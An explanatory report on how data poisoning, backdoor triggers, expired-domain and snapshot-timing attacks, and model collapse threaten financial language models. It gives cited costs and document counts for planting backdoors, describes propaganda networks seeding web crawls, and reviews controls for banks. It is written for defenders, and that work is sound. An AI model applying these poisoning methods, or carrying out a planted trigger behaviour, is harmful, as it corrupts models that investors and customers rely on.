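# Data poisoning and model-generated training data in financial language models

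## What financial language models learn from and how their training data can go wrong

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train or adapt a financial language model on financial text so that it can score the sentiment of news, summarise company filings, answer customers' questions or supply signals to a trading desk. How it handles a sentence about a bond or a profit warning depends largely on its training corpus, the text it learned from. This corpus usually includes a mixture of news, regulatory filings, analysts' research, web pages and social media, and increasingly text that other models wrote.

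Training data can damage a model in two ways. In data poisoning, someone deliberately adds or alters material to change how the model behaves. Model collapse happens when developers train successive models on the output of earlier ones until the models lose accuracy or variety. This can happen without anyone intending harm.

### How a model learns to score a headline

A trading desk might want to label the invented headline "Norvale narrows annual loss after closing two plants" as positive, neutral or negative. A program that counts negative words will label it negative because it contains "loss" and "closing". An analyst would more likely label it positive because the loss got smaller. A language model arrives at the analyst's label in stages.

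In the first stage, pretraining, developers feed the model a huge amount of general text and train it to predict each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the ones before. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, the penalty is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to reduce the penalty. This is enough for the model to learn that a "narrowing" loss is getting smaller, but the training text includes no instructions about the desk's labels.

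Continued pretraining repeats the same procedure on a large body of text from one field. Financial text contains many stories in which a narrower loss comes shortly before words such as "shares rose", so the model becomes more likely to predict such words after a narrower loss.

Fine-tuning comes last and uses a much smaller dataset of example tasks with their answers, in this case headlines with their labels. Developers often calculate the penalty on the answer alone, so the model learns mostly from the labels. If somebody has marked narrower losses as negative throughout the dataset, the model will tend to do the same, regardless of what it learned earlier.

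Sentiment scores usually feed into further decisions, such as which shares to trade. Kirtac (2026), in *Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading*, began with 3.1 million US news items, kept the 973,481 that concerned 3,452 tradable companies, and used each model's sentiment scores to build simulated portfolios that bought some shares and sold others short. The larger language models beat a sentiment dictionary and older models, mostly because they did better on complex articles whose surface wording is misleading. Norvale's headline is misleading in the same way, and a person skimming such text would find it hardest to notice a wrong score.

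### What documented models train on

The best-known published training recipe is for BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model that the data company Bloomberg trained from scratch. The model is now dated, but Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023) itemised its training corpus in *BloombergGPT* more fully than most developers have itemised theirs since.

| Part of the corpus | Tokens (billions) | Share |
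|---|---|---|
| Financial web pages | 298 | 42.01% |
| News from other publishers, and Bloomberg TV transcripts | 38 | 5.31% |
| Company filings | 14 | 2.04% |
| Press releases | 9 | 1.21% |
| Bloomberg's own news and analysis | 5 | 0.70% |
| The Pile (public collection of web text, books, code and papers) | 184 | 25.9% |
| C4 (public collection of web pages) | 138 | 19.48% |
| Wikipedia | 24 | 3.35% |

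BloombergGPT's training dataset contains roughly 709 billion tokens, of which Bloomberg used 569 billion to train the model. Just over half of the dataset is financial, and web pages make up about 82% of that financial text. Bloomberg chose the sites, favouring ones it considered high in quality, but it classified the pages only roughly, mostly by the location of the web domain. Filings that US public companies must prepare by law make up about 2% of the whole dataset, and Bloomberg's own journalism makes up less than 1%.

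More recent developers tend to start from somebody else's open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, so they inherit a pretraining corpus they did not choose. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (Caillaut, Qader and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Dragon LLM adapted models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families using 2.03 million samples. Of these, 54.4% were financial, 19.8% were translation and 15.6% were general text, while the rest covered document-based question answering, mathematics and code. The training mixed raw documents with worked examples, which blurs the line between continued pretraining and fine-tuning.

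The developers used other models at nearly every step of building that dataset. Qwen3 235B, a large open-weight model, labelled a sample of web documents as financial or not, and a small classifier trained on those labels sorted the rest. Qwen3 then graded the surviving documents for accuracy and clarity. Several large models wrote question-and-answer pairs from documents, Qwen3 scored the collected examples out of five, and the team kept those that scored at least four. All of this is model-generated data in the broad sense, meaning text, labels or records that a model produces and developers then use to train a model. Many papers call it synthetic data. A grade used to decide whether a document stays in the corpus also affects the next model, even though the grade never appears in the training text.

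Okochi, Sim and Okada (2026) of Nomura Research Institute, in *Constructing Synthetic Instruction Datasets for Improving Reasoning in Domain-Specific LLMs*, continued the pretraining of two open-weight models on Japanese financial text filtered from public sources such as Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. For fine-tuning, they built 1.44 million samples, about 9.5 billion tokens, with answers and written-out reasoning generated by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They then used the same model to decide which samples were good enough to keep.

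The adapted version of the smaller OpenAI model averaged 72.5 on a Japanese financial benchmark, against 66.9 for OpenAI's official version with reasoning switched on. Model-generated data is therefore not contamination in itself, and a firm that banned it outright would give up something useful. The benchmark does not show whether gpt-oss-120b passed on errors that it also could not recognise when acting as a judge.

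At the small end, *FinVector-Market-4B* (Khaybullina, 2026) documents 22,000 examples for adapting a four-billion-parameter Qwen model. Of these, 4,500 are central-bank statements labelled by tone and 3,500 are questions about company reports. The other 14,000 are synthetic, but Khaybullina describes them as generated programmatically, so a language model may not have written them. Training took 32 minutes on a single graphics processor. A firm can repeat such short training runs often, and each run is another chance for bad examples to get in.

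### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which the adversary controls a subset of the training data and inserts or modifies samples in it. In model poisoning, the adversary instead controls the model and its parameters. A bank that downloads an open-weight model has to worry about both, since inspecting its own documents will not reveal what a supplier did to the parameters.

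Some poisoning makes a model worse overall. Other poisoning plants a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular word, phrase or topic, called the trigger. For example, an attacker might teach a sentiment model to score any headline containing a certain odd phrase as positive, and to behave normally otherwise. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, distinguish fixed triggers, such as an inserted string, from triggers based on a concept or a style of syntax. A search for suspicious words would miss the second kind.

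The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted:

attack success rate = triggered inputs that yield the attacker's output ÷ all triggered inputs tested

Suppose a tester inserts the trigger phrase into 200 plainly negative headlines and the model labels 180 of them positive, a rate of 90%. To interpret that rate, the tester needs the model's results on the same headlines without the phrase. If the model labels 10 of those positive, its ordinary error rate is 5% and the phrase accounts for the rest. Researchers also report clean performance, which is how well the model does on inputs without the trigger. An effective backdoor barely changes clean performance, so a poisoned model can pass a standard accuracy test.

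NIST holds that backdoor attacks require control of the data both in training and when the model is running, because someone has to place the trigger in the live input. Fendley and colleagues allow for attacks in which nobody tampers with the live input. In finance, the trigger could be a company's name. If an attacker wants favorable scores for Norvale, every news article that names the company will contain the trigger. The broader view therefore seems safer for a bank to plan around.

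### Errors that nobody planted

Most flaws in training data are unintentional. A legal commentary published on Mondaq in 2026 counts inaccurate, stale, unrepresentative or badly labelled data as poisoning only if someone manipulated it deliberately, on the grounds that unintentional flaws and poisoning require different investigation, legal analysis and repair.

The documented financial corpora have flaws that nobody intended. Khaybullina checked her dataset and found no duplicate rows and no overlap between the training and test groups. A later audit still found pages from the same annual filings in both groups, because she had grouped the data by page, and also found inconsistencies in the stored answers to calculation problems. *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models* (2025) built a corpus of US company filings, but its cleaning software recovered too little text from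 about 9.6% of the downloaded filings, so those were left out. If the filings that are hard to parse come disproportionately from certain kinds of company, the model will learn less about those companies.

A wrong label has the same effect on a model whether a tired annotator or a fraudster wrote it, but the pattern of errors differs. Careless errors may be scattered or may follow some quirk of the software, whereas a poisoner picks examples that push the model in one direction and are likely to survive the checks. Proof of intent will usually come from finding out who could change the document and when, rather than from the document itself.

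False text can also mislead a model after training. NIST separates attacks at the training stage from attacks at the deployment stage, when the model is already in use. For example, if someone posts a fake press release about Norvale and the sentiment model processes it that morning, the score is wrong but the model's parameters do not change. Once staff remove the press release, it no longer affects the scores. Deleting the source document would not fix a poisoned model, because the learned behaviour would remain. The Mondaq commentary uses "poisoning" more broadly, to include tampering with the reference documents that a model looks up while answering, even though this does not change the parameters. A single fake can mislead the model today and also poison next year's corpus if a web crawler collects it.

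Training on model output can degrade a model without anyone intending it. Suppose a bank's model assigns the label "neutral" slightly too often, and the bank uses its labels to train a successor. The successor's training data then contains fewer positive and negative examples than it should, so the successor may lean a little more towards neutral. If it labels the data for a third model, the lean can grow. This example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure the size of the effect. Researchers also define model collapse differently, some by falling accuracy and others by shrinking variety. Since there is no culprit to find, the bank needs to know what share of its data came from models, and from which ones.

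In a bank's accounts of risk, both failures count as operational risk. The Basel Committee's *Definitions and application*, part of the international rules on bank capital, defines this as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people or systems, or from external events. The definition applies whether or not an adversary was involved. It includes legal risk, such as fines and private settlements, but excludes strategic and reputational risk. A settlement with customers whom a damaged model misadvised would therefore count, but business lost later because the bank's reputation suffered would not.

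### The public record in finance

A news search in October 2026 found no publicly confirmed case of a financial firm's language model being poisoned in training. The search did not cover incident databases or regulators' enforcement records, which may contain one.

Public material on data poisoning in finance consists of warnings and forecasts. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, lists data poisoning in its AI governance framework and describes how it could reach a firm, for instance through a compromised market data feed or a credit model that keeps learning from unchecked inputs, but the entry cites no incidents. Kommersant's *Интеллекту тесно в банках* (2026) reported that one Russian security firm expected AI systems to be a main or additional route in 5–7% of that year's attacks on large lenders, with poisoning among the chief tactics. ITPro's *The hidden cost of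 data poisoning in machine learning* relies on research experiments.

A lack of reported attacks should give a bank only limited comfort. A backdoor causes no losses or publicity until someone triggers it. Even then, it may look like ordinary model error, as the Mondaq commentary points out, unless the firm tests for it specifically. A bank that did find one would have obvious commercial reasons not to disclose it. Nobody outside the firms concerned can say how often these attacks happen, so estimates of the danger have to rest on experiments, most of them on models unrelated to finance.

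### An imagined bank

An example with an invented bank makes percentages of a corpus easier to picture. The bank downloads an open-weight model and continues pretraining it on 50 million financial documents of about 1,000 tokens each, or about 50 billion tokens in total. It then fine-tunes the model on 20,000 examples. It retrains the model every year.

These sizes are plausible. *FinBERT2* (2025) describes a financial corpus of 32 billion tokens, half of it analysts' reports, and the financial half of BloombergGPT's training data was about seven times as large as the bank's. Some adaptations use much less data. The corpus of company filings in *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models* had only 400 million tokens. The 20,000 examples are close to Khaybullina's 22,000 and far below the 1.44 million at Nomura Research Institute.

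The figure of 1,000 tokens per document is the least certain assumption. BloombergGPT's financial documents averaged about 207 tokens, while the analysts' reports used to train FinBERT2 averaged roughly 6,000. At those lengths, 50 billion tokens could be about 240 million short documents or 8 million long ones, so any claim about "one document in so many" depends on the assumed length.

At the stated sizes, one document is 0.000002% of the continued-pretraining corpus, and 1% of the corpus is 500,000 documents. One fine-tuning example is 0.005% of its set, and 1% of that set is 200 examples. The fine-tuning set determines what the label "positive" means, but if its examples are as long as Khaybullina's, about 385 tokens each, it has only one token for about every 6,500 in the continued-pretraining corpus.

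The 20,000 examples are also easier for a person to check than the 50 million documents. At one item a minute, a full-time employee could read all the examples in about two months, but the documents would take more than 400 years, and the bank retrains every year.

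## Trace each source and who can alter it

Nobody at the bank can read 50 million documents, but they come from far fewer sources, and a small team can examine each source. The team needs to know who can write to the source, what checks come before publication, whether the text can change after the bank has approved it, and what evidence the bank can keep. The team puts the answers in a provenance record, which states where each document came from, when the bank collected it, who could alter it and whether a model wrote it.

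The table is a starting point. Practice varies between countries and suppliers, particularly for filings, press releases, licensed news and labelling, so the bank should confirm those rows itself.

| Source | Who can write to it | Checks before publication | Can it change after review? | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawls | Owners of millions of domains, and visitors who can post on their pages | None that cover the whole web | The live page can; the archived copy normally stays the same | Address, crawl date, hash of the text |
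| Wikipedia | Almost anyone | Few; volunteers mostly correct edits afterwards | The article can; a published snapshot stays the same | Snapshot date, revision number |
| Regulatory filings | The company, its filing agent, or someone who steals their login | Identity and format checks; regulators review some filings, often later | Corrections usually arrive as separate amendments | Filing number, time, links to amendments |
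| Press-release services | Customers who pay | Depends on the service | Yes, through corrections and withdrawals | Issuer, release number, every version |
| Social media | Any account holder, including bots and hijackers | Usually none | Yes, through edits and deletions | Account and post numbers, time collected |
| Licensed news | The publisher's staff and its own suppliers | Editing | Yes, through updates and retractions | Signed delivery, version, correction notices |
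| Outsourced labels | Annotators, their managers, anyone with access to the labelling tool | Whatever the contract requires | Yes, until the bank locks the file | Who labelled each item, when, and under which instructions |
| Internal documents | Staff, contractors, and customers whose messages the bank files | Sign-off for research notes, often none for email | Yes, unless the bank locks them | Author, edit history, access log |
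| Datasets from public hubs | The uploader, and the owners of any web pages the dataset points to | Often little | Yes | Exact version, hash, list of original sources |
| Model weights from public hubs | The uploader, and indirectly everyone who wrote to the model's training corpus | Scans for malicious code, which do not test the model's behaviour | Yes, if the bank always downloads the latest version | Exact version, hash, supplier's statement about training data |

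A source can be dishonest even if only a few people can write to it. Norvale, for example, writes its own press releases and has an interest in its share price. But a named author gives the bank somebody to hold responsible.

A web page's domain name is also a poor guide to who wrote its text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studies text that outsiders place on other people's pages, such as public comments. A bank that approves a respected news site also approves its readers' comments, unless the collection software strips them out. Earlier research concentrated on Wikipedia, which supplies only 0.067% of the documents in the modern pretraining corpus that the paper cites. Ordinary web pages give an attacker a much larger target, although the planted text still has to survive crawling, text extraction and filtering.

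Web crawls are too large for a bank to approve page by page. Common Crawl's *April 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 2.19 billion pages from 35.4 million registered domains. About 660 million of the addresses, or 30%, were new, so even a bank that had vetted every earlier page would still have those to check. It can choose a short list of sites, as Bloomberg did, or accept that it does not know who wrote the web portion of its corpus.

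### Addresses that later lead somewhere else

Some public datasets contain only web addresses, each with a caption or label. Publishers release them this way because of storage costs, copyright and privacy. Each developer then downloads the content at those addresses, perhaps years after the publisher last looked at it.

If the owner of a site stops paying for its domain name, anyone can register the name after it expires and put new content at the old addresses. The developer then receives different data from what the publisher reviewed, which is why researchers call this attack split-view poisoning.

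Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how cheap it would be. They took ten public image datasets, looked up every domain in them, and priced the expired ones that were for sale. At 2023 prices, control of at least 0.01% of each dataset cost no more than $60 a year. A budget of $1,000 went further, as four of the datasets show:

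| Dataset | Released | Share on expired domains | Share an attacker could buy for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |

Older datasets tend to be more exposed, but new ones can be exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of it for under $1,000.

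To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each and logged the requests, returning only error messages. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They also checked two datasets for signs that somebody had already used the attack, and found only a domain dealer showing advertisements.

The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset released in the previous decade lacked these checks, and that three more had come out without them after their paper first appeared. This is fairly encouraging for a bank, because the remedy exists and the bank can ask whether a supplier uses it.

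All of these prices come from image datasets. A list of web addresses for financial articles would have the same weakness, but the cost of exploiting it may differ. If an attacker controlled 0.01% of the imagined bank's corpus, that would be 5,000 documents. Finance also has plenty of abandoned websites, since banks fail and brokers merge. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier research in which attackers exploited the domains of defunct banks.

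### Edits timed to a snapshot

Wikipedia asks developers not to crawl its live pages and regularly publishes full snapshots instead. A snapshot cannot change later, which removes the problem of expired domains but allows an attack that researchers call frontrunning. If someone inserts a false statement just before the software copies an article, the snapshot will keep the statement even if an editor deletes it from the live page ten minutes later.

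At the time of the 2023 study, the software copied articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so an outsider could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. Editors took more than an hour to make about 32% of their corrections. From these two findings, Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits to English Wikipedia would end up in the snapshot. For the other languages they studied, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

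The researchers didn't edit any articles themselves, and their estimate ignores the account bans and rate limits that would stop anyone from editing millions of articles. But an attacker targeting Norvale needs to edit only one article, and can try again at the next snapshot. Articles about small companies probably have few regular editors, so a false statement would stay up longer.

### What has changed since 2023

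Six of the datasets now come with hashes, short codes that reveal whether a file has changed, and the most popular download tool can check them. Researchers have also found the expired-domain problem in software. Maven Central, a public store of software packages, grants publishing rights to whoever controls the matching domain name. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) explains that a person who registers an expired domain can therefore publish new versions of packages that other programs already trust and may download automatically.

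A source can also change owners without anything expiring. The same paper describes a buyer who acquired the company that made a WordPress plugin with over 20,000 active installations, then released versions of the plugin containing a backdoor. Here, "backdoor" means a hidden way into software, rather than behaviour that a model has learned. The bank's inventory should therefore include a date for rechecking who owns each source.

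If a bank downloads a poisoned model from a public hub, it cannot count on further training to fix the model. NIST cites research in which backdoors survived later fine-tuning and safety training.

Some people now also run tools designed to feed bad text to AI crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) counted 151 data-poisoning actions in online discussions, and 64 involving tarpits, which trap crawlers in worthless pages. One tool, Poison Fountain, dates from December 2025 and targets language models. People in these discussions disagree about whether it works. In 11 threads, commenters claimed that its output gets past the filters on training data, while in 16 they expected the filters to remove it. These opinions are good evidence that people intend to poison training data, but they don't reliably show whether the poisoning works.

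### Attempts to seed the web

The best-documented campaign is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites unrelated to the newspaper. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that a French government agency exposed the network in February 2024, when it had more than 190 sites, and that investigators later counted over 3.6 million articles in 2024 alone. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, researchers at the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, argued that the network's main audience was machines, a practice they called "LLM grooming".

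The volume of articles proves publication. It does not prove that chatbots use them, or that any model has learned from them.

There is good evidence that chatbots retrieve the Pravda network's articles when they search the web for an answer. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found the network's claims in 33% of chatbot responses. NewsGuard referred to the chatbots' "retrieved data", which need not have been in their training data, despite Meduza's headline. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), also reports links to the network in Wikipedia's sources and in the notes that X users attach to posts.

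*References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, an appendix to a chatbot audit by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), shows that how often chatbots cite these domains depends on the question. The audit concludes that such citations reflect gaps in the available information rather than manipulation. If reputable sites have written little about a subject, a search is more likely to return less reputable ones. Searches about a small, thinly traded company could have the same problem, although the audit did not test that.

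Showing that articles entered a model's training data is much harder. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even if all 40,000 were in a single crawl of two billion pages, they would make up about 0.002% of it. Developers also filter Common Crawl before they train on it.

DFRLab then tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open-weight model from Meta, by giving it the first sentence of an article and checking whether it continued with the original text. Most Pravda articles appeared after December 2023, when the model's training data ends, so the test could not cover them. The model reproduced an older article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The close match is strong evidence that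 the model trained on the text, though the copy it trained on may not have come from Common Crawl.

The same test failed for Reliable Russian News, a site from another Russian campaign, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. A model can learn from a text without being able to recite it, so the failure does not prove that Meta excluded the site. Still, it shows that the bank can conclude little from finding a page in a crawl. DFRLab writes that the Pravda material will almost certainly skew future models, but its tests do not support a claim that strong.

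The most relevant result for finance comes from DFRLab's examination of Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms. Common Crawl had stored many of the network's pages without article text, because the text loads only when a browser runs the page's code. Paid press releases on the same sites used plain text, and the model reproduced one of them almost exactly. It also reproduced phone numbers and web addresses from company announcements. Companies use paid releases to announce results and deals, so these announcements can end up in a general-purpose model long before a bank downloads the model.

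*Scam2Prompt* (2025) adds evidence that harmful web material reaches models. In its tests, four models from three companies produced addresses on malicious domains, and all four produced addresses on the same 2,029 domains. The paper attributes the overlap to the public web that all three companies collect from. That seems the most likely explanation, and it would matter to any bank whose model answers customers' questions. But scammers put up these sites to defraud people and may never have thought about language models. No comparable campaign aimed at financial language models is known.

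### Controls, and what each one misses

The main official advice is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages operators of critical infrastructure to review it. Most of the advice applies to banks, although it is not specific to them.

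**Fixed copies.** The bank should store the text it reviewed and train on that copy rather than download the text again. An attacker who later buys the domain can't change the stored copy, but any poison already in it remains. The bank also needs the legal right to keep the copy. Relying on a public archive to keep it is risky because publishers may ask the archive to delete their content, as a trade body for US publishers asked Common Crawl to do for its members in June 2026 (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*).

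**Hashes.** A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code. A common one, SHA-256, always produces 64 characters. Suppose the bank stores a Norvale press release that puts the annual loss at 12 million euros, and records its hash. If somebody changes 12 to 21, the altered file produces a different code, so the training software can reject it. But if Norvale lied about the 12 million in the first place, the code will still match, because a hash only shows whether the file has changed since the bank recorded the hash.

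Hash checks also fail on harmless changes. Carlini and colleagues rechecked a dataset of 3.3 million images five years after its first download. About 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, since the check fails even if a website resizes a picture. Web pages with rotating advertisements would probably match even less often. Hashing its stored text makes more sense for the bank than repeatedly comparing that text with the live page.

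Wikipedia could make its snapshots harder to poison by copying articles in random order over 24 hours. Carlini and colleagues estimate that about 89.5% of articles would then escape a randomly timed malicious edit, given that editors took 2.5 hours on average to spot vandalism. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot back and apply its trusted editors' corrections before release. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%.

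A bank cannot change Wikipedia's snapshot schedule, but it can take a snapshot, wait a few weeks and drop any passage that editors have since removed. The delay hardly matters for a model that the bank retrains once a year. Waiting does not help with subtle falsehoods that editors miss, or with pages that nobody corrects. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found 9,676 pages in Common Crawl containing instructions aimed at language models, and many of those instructions had stayed up for a long time.

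A digital signature shows which key holder approved a file and whether anyone has changed it since. The agencies want every revision signed by the person who made it, and a provenance database to which staff can add entries but not alter old ones undetected. The software should verify the database before each training run, and if the check fails, the bank should stop the run and audit the data. These measures defend well against outside tampering and make insiders easier to trace, but they don't protect against an authorised employee who signs a false label or a thief who has stolen the key.

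**Contract terms.** The agencies suggest that buyers require suppliers of data and models to certify that their products contain no *known* compromised data. This is a weak promise, because a supplier that never checked can sign it honestly. The bank would learn more if the contract required the supplier to list its sources, send corrections, report changes of ownership and keep old versions for inspection. Free datasets and models from a public hub usually come with no such contract, so the bank has to rely on what the developer has published.

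TildeOpen's developers excluded the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions from their training data. Blocking domains takes little effort, but it doesn't catch the same text when someone reposts it on an unlisted domain.

For crawled data, the agencies suggest trusting material only when it appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many of them. This works badly for financial news because one press release can appear word for word on dozens of sites, and the Pravda network alone has more than 190. The bank would have to count independent authors rather than websites, which is much harder to automate. The bank would also lose accurate reporting that only one newspaper carried.

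The agencies say nobody can yet prescribe a precise way to filter malicious text out of web-scale data, and they advise organisations that cannot check the data themselves not to use web-crawled datasets for now. A bank could follow that advice for its own 50 million documents by using only filings, licensed news and its own research, but almost any open-weight model it downloaded would already have been trained on a web crawl.

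## Estimate how much poison would be enough

Suppose an attacker gets 250 poisoned documents into the imagined bank's corpus of 50 million. The bank can dilute the poison by adding clean text if the attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the corpus. If success depends on the number of poisoned documents instead, adding clean text helps little, and each new source may give the attacker another place to plant them.

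Earlier research mostly assumed that the poisoned share of the training data mattered. Experiments since late 2025 suggest that the number of poisoned documents matters instead, at least for simple planted behaviour. None of the experiments below tested a financial language model, so a bank has to extrapolate from results in general-purpose models and in medicine.

### Four attacks at a tenth of a percent

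Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of general text. Poison made up 0.1% of the text and consisted of conversations between a user and an assistant. They then turned each model into a chatbot using clean data, first fine-tuning it on good answers and then training it on pairs of better and worse answers. They called an attack persistent if the finished chatbot still behaved measurably differently from an unpoisoned one.

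| Attacker's aim | Trigger needed? | Result in the finished chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Make the output useless | Yes | Persisted: random characters in reply to up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Make the model repeat a confidential prompt | Yes | Persisted, more strongly in larger models |
| Make the model comply with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable rise in unsafe answers |
| Make the model prefer one product, or believe a false fact | No | Persisted at every size |

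The failure in the third row is little reassurance, because the poisoned models could not write coherent harmful answers even before their safety training, so that training had nothing to remove. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this behaviour takes more examples to learn, and a more capable model might be able to produce such answers.

The experiment tested smaller shares of poisoned data only for the attack that makes output useless. That attack worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and it still clearly persisted at 0.001%, or one million tokens. Every model was trained on 100 billion tokens, so the number of poisoned tokens rose and fell with their share, and the experiment cannot show which of the two mattered.

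### Steering a preference between two companies

The fourth attack is the closest to what a fraudster might want from a financial language model. It needs no trigger, so it affects everyone who asks about the chosen company.

The researchers drew up 50 pairs of competing products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 factual comparisons. For each pair, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write 50 questions, each with two opposite answers. They put 40 of the questions into the training text with the answer the attacker wanted and kept the other ten for testing. The attack succeeded if the model gave the attacker's preferred answer a higher probability than the opposite one.

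Poisoned models favoured the attacker's choice more often than clean ones did, for both products and facts. Zhang and colleagues show the sizes of these shifts only in charts, whose scale stops at 25 percentage points. The test also compares the probabilities of two prewritten sentences, so a model could assign a slightly higher probability to "HP is better" than to the reverse and still give a balanced answer when a customer asks. Nobody checked whether this preference would change a sentiment score.

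Promoting one company probably takes less poison than 0.1% of the corpus. The researchers seem to have used all 100 comparisons to poison a single model of each size, judging by the number of models they planned to release. If they divided the poison equally, each comparison had about a million tokens, or 0.001% of the corpus.

A 2026 experiment in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* supports this estimate, because it gave each model only one comparison to learn, favouring Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. With poison at 0.001% of the tokens, a model of 1.3 billion parameters preferred the attacker's company in 63.7% of test items, against 52.5% for a clean model. After clean fine-tuning, the gap shrank from 11.2 points to 2.3, which could be noise because the test had only 20 held-out items per comparison.

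These models read about 40 tokens of text per parameter, so larger models read more text. This makes it possible to compare a small model with a larger one that met a similar amount of poison in roughly ten times as much text:

| Poisoned tokens | Smaller model, larger share | Larger model, share ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.3 million | 65M parameters, 0.01%: +9.5 points | 709M parameters, 0.001%: +11.1 points |
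| 0.5–0.6 million | 150M parameters, 0.01%: +16.0 | 1.3B parameters, 0.001%: +11.2 |
| 2.6–2.8 million | 65M parameters, 0.1%: +18.6 | 709M parameters, 0.01%: +17.6 |
| 5–6 million | 150M parameters, 0.1%: +20.1 | 1.3B parameters, 0.01%: +18.7 |

The number of poisoned tokens predicts these results better than their share of the training data does. If the share determined success, the right-hand column would be much weaker throughout, but it is clearly weaker in only one row. However, the models compared differ in size as well as in the amount of training text. All the figures are for models before fine-tuning.

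### The case for a fixed number

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) designed their experiments to separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, mostly on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget efficiently. The largest model was therefore trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They used 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at every model size.

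Each poisoned document began as ordinary text, continued with the trigger and ended in random tokens. The researchers measured the damage by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average penalty −log *p*. If a model gives every token a probability of one in 50, its perplexity is 50. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50, roughly the point at which the text becomes visibly incoherent.

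With 250 documents, the rise was over 200 in models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. The attack therefore worked on the largest model even though the poisoned share of its training text was more than 20 times smaller.

One possible explanation is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which happened to cancel out the dilution. To check, the researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. The attack worked about equally well, though these amounts cover only a fourfold range.

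The fine-tuning experiments vary the amount of clean data over a wider range while holding the model fixed. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct so that a trigger would make it comply with harmful requests. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They also poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German, and 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave an attack success rate above 80% at every dataset size. Fifty examples are 5% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% of the largest.

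For Llama, they summarised the results in an equation, where *n* is the total number of examples and *β* is the number of poisoned ones:

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*β*)

Setting the rate at 80% and solving for *β* gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000, so the number needed now depends very little on the size of the dataset. Souly and colleagues warn that other equations could fit the same data, so this one shouldn't be used beyond the sizes they tested.

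The amount of poison needed depends more on training settings than on dataset size. The learning rate controls how much the parameters change at each training step. When the researchers lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate to a sixteenth, the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% success rate rose from 20 to 90.

Another of their tests resembles continued pretraining. They took a 6.9-billion-parameter model from the public Pythia family at three points in its original training, the last almost at the end, and trained it further on poisoned text that switched from English to German. At every point, the model learned the switch after four fully poisoned batches, or about 4,100 examples. Its earlier training on clean text gave no visible protection. A bank that starts from a clean open-weight model should not expect that model's long training to protect against poisoning either.

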